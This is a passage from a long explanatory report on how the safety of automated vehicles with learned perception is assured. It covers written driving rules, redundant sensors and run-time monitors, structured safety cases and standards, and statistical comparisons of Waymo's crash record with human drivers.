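A car also cannot protect itself from everyone else. A car boxed in on a motorway has nowhere to go if the cars around it close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a car following the rules will not cause a crash. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no crashes.

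The fourth rule would help in Nolte and colleagues' case of the pedestrian between parked vehicles, because it makes the car allow for people it cannot see. But how much the car slows down depends on how fast engineers assume a hidden person might move. The proof does not determine that speed, so engineers have to choose it. If they choose a walking pace, the car will not allow for a running child.

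The rules also assign responsibility, which is separate from preventing injury. On a road where cars have priority, the rules let a car proceed as if people on the pavement will stay there. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.9 metres a second. With the same values as before, the car's stopping distance under the rules is about 35 metres, so she has stepped out too close for the basic rule to hold the car responsible for hitting her. The fifth rule still requires the car to avoid her if it can, and here it can, because braking at 6 metres per second squared takes only 23 metres.

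### A pedestrian missing from the list

The main objection to this approach is that the rules apply only to objects that perception reports. In the earlier example of the woman carrying plywood, if perception misses her, the decision module has no distance to calculate, and the car can drive into her without breaking a rule. Late detection can also lead to a collision. In the example, the car has only 16 metres left when it detects her. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared after the usual half-second delay, it still hits her at about 33 km/h.

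Hasuo lists perception errors among the open problems for RSS and names learned components as a major source of these errors. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-inventor of RSS, made a similar point in 2018, a week after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. In Mobileye's *When It Comes to AV Safety Experience Counts*, he called detecting and classifying objects a basic building block but still "a challenging task".

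Written rules are still useful, although the objection limits what they can achieve. They can stop a planner from driving too close to a lorry that the car has detected. In Look's simulations, a rule-based planner avoided some of the learned planner's crashes while using the same perception. But the rules need a list of objects, and nobody has managed to specify the task of producing that list.

### Independent sensors

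Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed three perception systems based on different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability p in an hour of driving. If the chance that two of them miss it together is at most c times what it would be if they failed independently, then

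P(the majority misses it) ≤ 3 c p²

With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, the limit is 3 in 10 billion. Developers could then test each system over roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Testing the combined system directly for a failure rate of one in a billion would take about a billion hours.

Nearly all of this saving depends on c being small. Suppose 1 per cent of each system's misses have a cause that also makes a second system miss. The chance that a given pair fails together is then 1 in 10 million, so c is 1,000. The limit for the majority rises to 3 in 10 million, or 300 times the target of one in a billion. Developers would struggle to measure c directly, because joint failures as rare as the calculation requires would hardly ever appear in 100,000 hours of data.

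Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for expecting different sensors to make mostly separate errors. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, whereas lidar may report "ghosts", objects that aren't there. These reasons are plausible for weather and reflections, but they do not apply to a child behind a parked van, who is hidden from both cameras and lidar. Systems can also share a mistake if developers train them on labels made with the same instructions.

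Separate sensors are most useful when the checker has a simpler task. It doesn't have to recognise the woman with the plywood as a pedestrian if its lidar detects something solid in the lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses a lidar obstacle detector that engineers can verify and that doesn't use the learned perception results. The design also uses lane detection from the main driving software to judge which obstacles matter. This makes the car less cautious, but slightly increases the risk if all of the main software's inputs fail.

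*Certified Control* argues that the classic run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the system while it drives, cannot have all the properties it needs in an automated vehicle. The paper proposes requiring the main controller to give the monitor evidence that a proposed action is safe. For example, the controller could supply lidar measurements that reach far enough down the lane, and lie close enough together, to show that no obstacle is there. Failing to detect a pedestrian would then not be enough for the car to proceed, because the monitor requires positive evidence that the lane is empty. But heavy rain may prevent the controller from producing that evidence, and the car would then have to slow down or stop even if the road were clear.

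Needless braking is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that braking hard at high speed for a ghost, an obstacle that isn't there, can be dangerous if another car is behind. Majority voting among three systems also protects against ghosts, because two systems must report the same danger. If any one system could trigger an emergency stop, the car would fail to detect fewer people but would brake for every ghost that any system reported.

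Voting works only for yes-or-no questions, because three systems can give three different answers about something like where a lane runs. Mobileye's *Driving AI* describes a design for such cases. A primary system proposes a path and a guardian checks it. If the guardian rejects the path, the car follows a fallback system instead. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems adds complexity and can itself fail, and that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect these problems.

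### Plausibility checks and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check for signs that perception has gone wrong. For example, it can raise an alarm if a pedestrian disappears from the list of detected objects while she should still be in view.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested this idea by adding a monitor to a camera-based pedestrian detector in the CARLA driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of video frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector failed the requirement 31 times without warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking her. In the two it missed, the detector had confidently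 labelled a person as another object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that error.

The result of 29 out of 31 provides little evidence about other kinds of failure, such as a person whom the detector never reports, because Yang and Wang counted failures with nearly the same rule that the monitor applied. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent, and a car that braked for no reason that often would be unusable.

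Other monitors learn the warning signs. *EvoEye* (2026) combines signals from perception, prediction, planning and control into a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision in the next few seconds. Such a monitor may detect patterns that nobody thought to write down. But it takes its list of obstacles from the system it monitors, and it is another learned function that developers have to validate.

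Engineers can also check whether an input resembles the training data. This check is meant to catch distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. One common method is to train a second network to compress and rebuild the training images. The network rebuilds similar images well, so a poor copy suggests that the input is unlike the training data. This method is attractive in an open context because engineers do not have to list the strange things that might appear on the road.

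But how unfamiliar an image is doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the scene is. A newly painted shop front may trigger the alarm, while a pedestrian in an otherwise ordinary scene may not. The woman in the earlier example accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the values in the image, so a measure of the whole image hardly changes when she appears. If engineers set the threshold so that one ordinary image in 1,000 raises an alarm, a system processing ten images a second will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row removes the random ones, but it delays the response to real danger. Yang and Wang note that such detectors depend on the particular model and data and offer no firm guarantees.

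After an alarm, the car needs a way to continue operating. *Connected Dependability Cage* describes a car that runs several different perception models and excludes any whose output deviates strongly from the rest. The car can also switch to a simpler perception system that does not use AI. However, the models may all make the same mistake and so raise no alarm.

### The Argus experiment

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a complete arrangement of this kind on three end-to-end driving models, TCP, UniAD and VAD. They used 220 short routes and 20 long ones in CARLA, and ran every experiment five times. Their monitor predicts how the car and everything around it will move over the next three seconds, and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and cases where the car has stalled without good reason. It hands control to a fallback planner only after several recent frames show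 a hazard, so that a single bad prediction doesn't trigger the switch. The fallback planner steers around obstacles and sets the speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that PDM-Closed also uses. The end-to-end model regains control after a run of frames without hazards.

Wang and colleagues report that Argus prevented 64.38 per cent of violations. This figure is the average of six percentages, one for each type of violation on each set of routes, so it weights collisions and stalling equally. Stalling fell by 75 per cent on the short routes and 77 per cent on the long ones, and collisions fell by 51 and 66 per cent respectively. Wang and colleagues also report that the driving score rose by an average of 150 per cent, but much of this comes from the long routes, where the average score rose from about 0.6 to 1.8 out of 100. No model completed a long route without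 a violation, whether or not it used Argus.

The monitor in the main test used its own learned perception, based on camera images. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with perfect information from the simulator. The table shows collisions per kilometre on the short routes.

| Driving model | Without Argus | With Argus, using cameras | With Argus, perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
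| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Argus clearly helped all three models. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle at night. UniAD alone hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h, while UniAD with Argus stopped in time. But about four collisions per kilometre remained even when the monitor was given the exact position of everything around it, so perception errors explain only a small part of the collisions it failed to prevent in this experiment. Some of the remaining crashes may have been other cars hitting the test car. Others may have occurred because the monitor's simple predictions of how road users would move were wrong.

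Wang and colleagues give a formal guarantee for Argus, but it assumes accurate perception and models of movement, and covers only the hazards they defined. The fallback planner's formula uses a braking value of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road, so a car maker could not adopt the settings unchanged.

In the experiment with camera-based perception, about 36 per cent of takeovers were unnecessary, and the monitor gave no timely warning of about 6 per cent of violations. In a smaller test with UniAD on ten routes, Wang and colleagues varied how much evidence the monitor needed before it acted. When a single suspicious frame was enough, it caught every violation, but 70 per cent of its takeovers were unnecessary. When eight of the last ten frames had to be suspicious, 40 per cent of takeovers were still unnecessary, and the monitor missed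 half of the violations.

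## The case for a structured safety argument in place of a full specification

Argus roughly halved the collisions of three driving models. A company that wants to put such a mix of learned parts, monitors and written rules on the road has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and justify that judgement to a regulator. Simon Burton, Lydia Gauerhof, Richard Hawkins and colleagues, at Bosch and the University of York, think a safety case can provide this justification without a complete specification. In it, engineers state what the learned component must guarantee and under which assumptions, then give evidence that each known cause of functional insufficiency is under control.

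### An argument for a pedestrian detector

In 2017 Burton and two colleagues outlined such an argument for a neural network that finds objects in camera images. They chose a fairly favourable case, in which the network stops learning before the car goes on sale, every car carries the same network, and the car can check the network's output against other sensors.

The top claim is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in the detector is acceptable. Burnt-out chips and programming mistakes belong in a separate argument under ISO 26262. Engineers make the top claim precise by setting numerical requirements. The detector must find people from a certain distance, locate them to within a certain sideways error, and keep its rates of missed people and false alarms below certain limits.

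These numbers depend on the rest of the car. A detector that finds people only within 10 metres is good enough if the car can always stop in 10 metres. With the earlier values for braking and delay, the car can do so only at speeds up to about 30 km/h.

The argument also lists assumptions. Engineers assume that they know which objects appear on the road and how often, that the camera is sharp enough to show a person at, say, 100 metres, and that this type of network can do the job if they train it well. Together, the requirements and assumptions make up the detector's safety contract. Five narrower claims then support the top claim, each directed at a known cause of insufficiency:

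| Claim | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The developers understand the environment, and the training data reflect it | The recordings contain very few children running into the road |
| The detector copes with distributional shift | A new kind of scooter becomes popular after the car goes on sale |
| The detector behaves consistently in critical situations | A change too small for people to notice turns a pedestrian into a road sign |
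| The detector works in the car as it did in training | The car's software filters images differently from the training computers |
| The detector still works after changes to the vehicle | A van carries the same camera half a metre higher |

Burton and his colleagues regarded distributional shift as inevitable in most open contexts. The claim about vehicle changes also covers software updates. Even if a new version is better on average, it should still handle every situation that the old one handled safely. Suppose an update cuts the number of people missed in 10,000 test images from 200 to 150, but the old version found 60 of those 150. The update has created a new danger for people like those 60.

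No single kind of evidence is enough for any of these claims. Developers can show how much training data they used and how well it covers the critical scenarios they know about. They can also make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. A map might show that the network was responding to the stripes of a crossing and not to the person on it.

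The network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from noise in the observation, such as a blurred image, and more training data will not reduce it. The rest comes from gaps in the model, so high uncertainty about people in wheelchairs may mean the training data contained too few of them.

Tests can use real, altered or computer-generated images, but generated images require the further assumption that the results also hold on the street. In the car, software can compare the detector's output with radar or check the developers' assumptions. If they assumed that one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair and the detector keeps finding one in five, either the detector is wrong or the car is somewhere they did not prepare for.

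### From "always correct" to "correct often enough"

Burton and colleagues expressed the contract in symbols in 2019. Let I be the set of all possible inputs, M the trained model and S the specification. The traditional requirement is that the model matches the specification for every input:

M(i) = S(i) for every i in I

For pedestrians, nobody has S. Burton and colleagues replace it with a guarantee, G, which covers only what safety requires, and a set of assumptions, A:

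G(i, M(i)) holds for every i in I for which A(i) holds

For example, G might require the detector to place every pedestrian to within 20 centimetres, while A might exclude images taken through a muddy lens, provided that another component detects the mud. To refute this version, a tester needs only one input that meets the assumptions and breaks the guarantee. Any realistic detector has such inputs, so Burton and colleagues ask for a probability, ρ, instead:

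ρ(G(i, M(i))) > required performance, for inputs for which A(i) holds

In words, the detector meets its guarantee with a required probability when the assumptions hold. That probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs, as with the wheelchairs outside the hospital, and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adds these frequencies to the formula.

Developers cannot measure this probability over all possible inputs. They take some measurement, E, on a sample, s, and infer the rest:

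E(s) > measurement target ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > required performance

Here E could be the share of test images that the detector gets right. Developers can also combine several measurements, each with its own target. The arrow is the weak point because it stands for an inference that mathematics alone cannot justify. Burton and colleagues want developers to argue that the sample could expose the faults that matter, that it represents the whole range of inputs, that the score correlates with safe performance, and that the result extends to undiscovered causes of failure.

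The contract makes the missing specification less of an obstacle but doesn't supply it. To check the guarantee G on a test image, someone still has to mark where the pedestrians are, so the annotators' uncertainty about construction workers also affects G. But engineers can leave out distinctions that don't affect safety. If the car must brake for a person on a scooter in any case, G doesn't need to specify whether that person is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

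### A 2 per cent miss rate

Suppose the contract lets the detector miss a pedestrian in 2 per cent of frames, because the tracking software needs to find her in only one frame out of five. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all five is

0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

or about 3 in a billion. At ten frames a second, the five frames take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

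But a miss can have a lasting cause, such as the sheet of plywood. If every miss does, the chance of missing her in all five frames is 2 per cent, about six million times the figure for independent misses. Even if only one miss in a hundred has a lasting cause, the chance is about 2 in 10,000, still some 60,000 times that figure.

The miss rate per frame is 2 per cent in all these cases, so it does not distinguish them. A useful guarantee would also limit how often the detector misses the same person in several consecutive frames, and developers would have to test it on video. But to confirm a rate of 3 in a billion directly with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 940 million encounters without a failure. They instead have to show what makes the detector miss people and why those causes are brief, rare or covered by another sensor.

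### What a test score can hide

One likely reason a detector keeps missing a person is that an object, such as a parked car or a pushchair, hides part of them. The usual evidence that a detector can find partly hidden people is a good score on a test set that includes them. Burton and colleagues used their CityPersons experiment, in which they found feature maps sensitive to legs, to examine how much such a score proves. They measured the network's internal activations, not how many more people it missed, so the experiment revealed a possible weakness but not how serious it was.

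An invented example shows how an acceptable score can hide such a weakness. Suppose nine in ten people in a test set have visible legs, and the detector misses 1 per cent of them. It misses 11 per cent of the others. The overall miss rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

which just meets the contract. But more than half of the misses involve hidden legs, and a parked car can easily hide someone's legs for five frames. The figure of 3 in a billion would then be far too low.

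Burton and colleagues treat their finding as evidence against relying on the test set alone. They accept that a failure on a realistic test image points to a real weakness. But test sets tend to share the biases of the training data, may contain few rare and critical cases, and are poorly suited to finding small input changes that cause a network to make errors. They recommend combining tests with methods that examine the network's internals or deliberately introduce faults, so that one method can find weaknesses another misses.

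### Where confidence runs out

Burton and Benjamin Herd, of Fraunhofer, later examined how far to trust the finished argument. They use the term "assurance uncertainty" for not knowing whether a safety argument is complete and valid. Even with good evidence, the argument may describe the context wrongly, or the evidence may not support the conclusion.

Burton and Herd grade this uncertainty using a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. Chance variation and statistical error are at the bottom, and developers can calculate them. For example, if a detector misses 200 people in 10,000 images, its miss rate is between about 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A higher level is doubt about whether the evidence is complete, such as whether the images include enough people at night. The top level is doubt about the structure of the problem, where nobody is sure which features of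 people and streets affect the detector.

Their analysis of a deep pedestrian detector reaches the top level almost immediately. Developers do not fully understand what makes something a pedestrian, so they can describe the range of inputs only in words and may not know about features that matter. This gap also weakens other parts of the argument. For example, to support a claim that an alarm for unfamiliar images reduces the risk, developers need to define a familiar image, which depends on the same incomplete description. They also have to show that unfamiliarity causes the detector's errors, but unfamiliar images are rare, so they have few to test.

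Like Salay and Czarnecki, Burton and Herd suggest requiring the detector to find every obstacle, human or not. They also suggest restricting the environment and gathering more evidence after release. They conclude that engineers may eventually build a convincing argument if the environment and task are uncertain but the system is well understood. Engineers might also build one for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, a convincing argument is "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies".

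A deep network that looks for pedestrians in unrestricted city traffic seems to belong in that last group. Burton and Herd do not say so directly, but they find that pedestrians are incompletely understood and that people can't interpret the network. Their example of success is a much simpler system, a learned chassis control function. Burton and other colleagues were able to build a comprehensive argument for it because they could establish the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. A structured argument can therefore replace a full specification only where developers have made the problem small enough to reach that certainty.

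### From research to standards and law

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at York published a procedure for building a structured safety argument, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). At each stage of development, from collecting data to installing the model in the vehicle, engineers use their results to fill in a template for part of the argument. Researchers have published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) object that the evidence AMLAS requires is complex and expensive to produce, and that engineers have to do most of the work by hand. They also object that the method does not fully address systems that keep learning in use.

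ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448's idea of functional insufficiency and covers hazards specific to AI, the quality of training and test data, and monitoring in use. Under this standard, work on the safety argument continues throughout the system's life, according to Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles as a whole. It links the existing safety standards and calls for companies, after release, to monitor their vehicles, investigate incidents and check the safety of every change.

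Deciding which components a safety argument should cover can be hard. ISO 26262 labels hazards below its lowest risk rating QM (quality management), and some engineers conclude that the components involved don't affect safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. Learned perception software wrongly classifies the road as suitable, and the driver lets go where the car needs a human to steer.

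Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. Their separate analysis under ISO 21448 found that it could cause severe injuries and that drivers could normally, but not always, control it, so the remaining risk had to be assessed further. A safety argument that covered only components rated ASIL A or higher would have left out this hazard.

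Regulators have also adopted the safety case. Loba and colleagues note that international rules already require manufacturers to provide a safety argument to obtain type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. In March 2026, the co-chair of the group drafting the UN's driverless regulations told the UN vehicle forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the rules do not set a single performance figure for every vehicle to reach.

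The forum put identical rules into two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer whose car is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, which matches the United Nations notice for the 1958 agreement.

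The European Union already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). An amendment took effect on 24 March 2026. It adds provisions for automated valet parking and removes earlier limits on the number of vehicles, so companies can produce such systems in large series (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026).

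In the United States, NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving System Guidance* lists the safety case as a possible chapter. China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards that will add more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

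| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (1958 agreement) | Draft; governments can object until the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation (1998 agreement) | Adopted in June 2026; each country must put it into national rules |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with amendments from March 2026 |
| US guidance on automated driving | Voluntary; public comments open until 31 July 2027 |
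| Chinese standards for Levels 3 and 4 | The ministry announced in June 2026 that it was preparing them |

Requiring manufacturers to submit a safety argument does not establish how good the argument must be. UN experts were still working on that question in mid-2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide and how authorities should interpret the rules, with a revised version due in September. Without such guidance, two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case.

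### One network for the whole drive

A safety contract is easiest to write for a component with a narrow task. Burton and his colleagues warned in 2017 that the requirements for end-to-end driving would have to be more abstract, such as "avoid collisions with other vehicles", and therefore much harder to measure. If the network outputs only a driving path, engineers have no estimate of a pedestrian's position to check. Waymo's design includes an explicit description of objects and roads, for which engineers could write a contract.

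Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, organise their argument around the development process instead. They replace their top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the more concrete claim that it meets all its requirements. They divide the work of showing this into three phases, requirements engineering, testing, and monitoring after release, with 15 stages in all. For each stage, they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials (including training data), organisation and measurements involved.

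If every stage has all six branches, the argument contains 90 smaller claims. This detail makes it harder to forget a task such as checking the annotators' training, but it also leaves many claims to get right. If the top claim depended on all 90, and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 40 per cent. The top claim may therefore be poorly supported even when every smaller claim is well supported, although real claims overlap and one mistake need not make a car dangerous.

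The bigger difficulty is replacing "acceptably safe" with "meets all its requirements". Chen and colleagues recognise that this step needs a supporting claim that the requirements are complete and correct. Nobody can establish that in an open context. Their template can show that a company has considered every stage of its own process, but the company may still have overlooked something specific, such as the space between two parked vehicles.

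Driving models that take instructions in ordinary language create a further problem, because a passenger might give a dangerous instruction, such as telling the car to reverse when a child is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses vision-language-action models, which combine camera images and language to produce driving actions. It offers two reusable argument templates, one for showing that a system refuses dangerous instructions and one for showing that it follows safe ones. The second matters because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

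Yu and colleagues apply the templates to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor. In their hazard analysis, they examine what a dangerous instruction could lead to in nine driving situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing. The resulting safety case sets out the claims that SimLingo would have to satisfy. They do not report how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction, so the case is better read as a plan for gathering evidence than as a demonstration of safety.

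They also find that the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context, and say that developers must explicitly label instructions as safe or dangerous. "Go a bit faster" may be fine on an empty motorway and dangerous outside a school. Labelling such cases requires the kind of judgement that nobody has managed to write down for driving in general, so it does not solve the problem of the missing specification.

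### Persuasive but incomplete arguments

A safety argument can look complete when it isn't, because every claim in the diagram may have a test report beneath it even though a hazard that nobody considered doesn't appear at all. Poddey and colleagues' warning about misleading arguments applies here, since a well-organised case may make reviewers less likely to look for what is missing.

The way companies write these arguments can make this worse. According to Loba and colleagues, many people in the car industry treat the argument as something to finish just before release, after design and testing. Loba and colleagues cite Hobbs and colleagues, who warn that a team that gathers its evidence first will tend to build the argument around whatever it has. This bias has led to severe incidents in aviation. A team with a million daytime images, for instance, might write a claim about "representative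 lighting" that those images support, and never consider an unlit road in the rain.

Loba and colleagues point out that managers need a convincing safety argument to protect themselves and their company from liability after an accident. This need is a good reason to take the work seriously, but it can also discourage a company from recording doubts that a court might later read.

Loba and colleagues want engineers to begin the safety argument with the first design ideas and revise it in every round of development. Engineers can then still change the design when they find a gap in the argument. If a team realises early that it cannot show that the car detects people behind parked vehicles, it can lower the speed or add a sensor. If it realises this a month before release, it is more likely to reword the argument instead.

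Another reply is to write the objections into the argument. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that Chen and colleagues use, these objections are called defeaters. Suppose the developers cite a good test score in a safety case as evidence that the detector finds partly hidden pedestrians. A reviewer who has read about the CityPersons experiment could add the defeater "the network may depend on seeing legs". The developers must then refute it with more than the test score, fix the problem, or openly accept the remaining risk.

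Defeaters give reviewers a reason to look for faults, but someone still has to think of each one. Volvo's engineers in Sweden would have had to consider what happens when a large animal leaves the ground. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters remain weaknesses of the method. Several research groups have tried using large language models to suggest defeaters. This may produce objections that a team would have missed, but the team would still have to work out which ones matter.

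Problems nobody anticipated may appear after release, so Burton and Herd treat the safety argument as provisional. Like Nolte and colleagues, they want developers to reassess the risk when an assumption fails and, if necessary, to restrict or withdraw the cars until there is a convincing new argument. Loosening the restrictions also requires another full assessment. The UN rules support this process by requiring monitoring. They also require manufacturers to equip each vehicle to record safety-relevant data, as UN News reports.

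Revision works only if someone notices the problem. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't log the miss, and if she steps back in time, there may be no sign that anything went wrong. Developers need another way to find out, such as a second sensor, a later review of the video or a complaint from the public. The rarer the fault, the longer they may have to wait. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day covers 10 million kilometres in 50 days. A fault that appears once in that distance would occur about seven times a year and could hurt someone each time.

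## The case for judging safety by the driving record

If a fault hurts people several times a year, it will eventually raise a fleet's crash rate, even if nobody knows what the fault is. Some people therefore want to judge automated vehicles by their driving record, asking whether they cause less harm than human drivers on the same roads. This test does not require a definition of a pedestrian. If a car fails to recognise the woman with the plywood and hits her, the crash counts against it even if nobody anticipated such a case. Cars in service also meet unusual situations at roughly their real frequency, which developers cannot reproduce when they collect test images.

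Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* uses Waymo's figures to argue for judging safety by the driving record. Waymo's cars had 13 crashes serious enough to set off an airbag over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, and Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 78 over the same distance in those cities. Waymo itself gives the record a smaller role, using a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release and the record to check that decision afterwards.

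### How many miles are enough

A short record can look good by luck. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and its true rate is λ deaths per mile. The probability of such a clean record is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Its probability falls to 5 per cent when λn is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So with no deaths in n miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is

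λ ≤ 3/n

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to the American death rate, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. For 3/n to be that low, n, the number of miles driven without a death, must be about 275 million. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

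Even then, the developers would have shown only that their cars are probably no worse than human drivers. To measure the cars' own death rate, they would have to count deaths. The 95 per cent margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

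Showing that one rate is lower than another is also hard when the two are close, because chance variation can hide the difference. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, developers would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence, and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. If the cars' rate were 80 per cent lower, about 580 million miles would be enough.

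Comparing rates also takes fewer miles when the events are more frequent. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that automated vehicles match that rate. Researchers therefore mostly compare injuries, airbag deployments and crashes reported to the police.

### The IIHS study

The most thorough independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, using the reports that companies must send to NHTSA under its Standing General Order on crashes involving driving automation.

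At the time, the order required companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers first reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about such a crash in an ordinary car without expensive sensors. They counted the 159 crashes for which they answered "yes" or "maybe".

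Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver. The comparison rate for human drivers comes from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates in the same urban areas. It excludes interstates and freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
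|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, but this hardly affects the result. If human drivers had divided their miles among the four cities as Waymo did, the reduction would be 67 per cent.

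The Austin figure is very weak evidence because it rests on two crashes. Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

Waymo's cars had injury crashes at a rate 81 per cent lower than human drivers. In another seven Waymo crashes, the severity of any injury was unknown. Even if all seven hurt someone, the rate would still be about 72 per cent lower. The study included only one qualifying crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo's cars are safer for either group. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

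### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's figures cover far more driving. In September 2026 it published results for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
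| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

These larger numbers are enough to answer some of the questions that the IIHS data left open. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted by its benchmark, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. In Austin, where it has now driven 21 million miles, its rate of injury crashes is 84 per cent below the benchmark. Waymo says it still has too few miles to make a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

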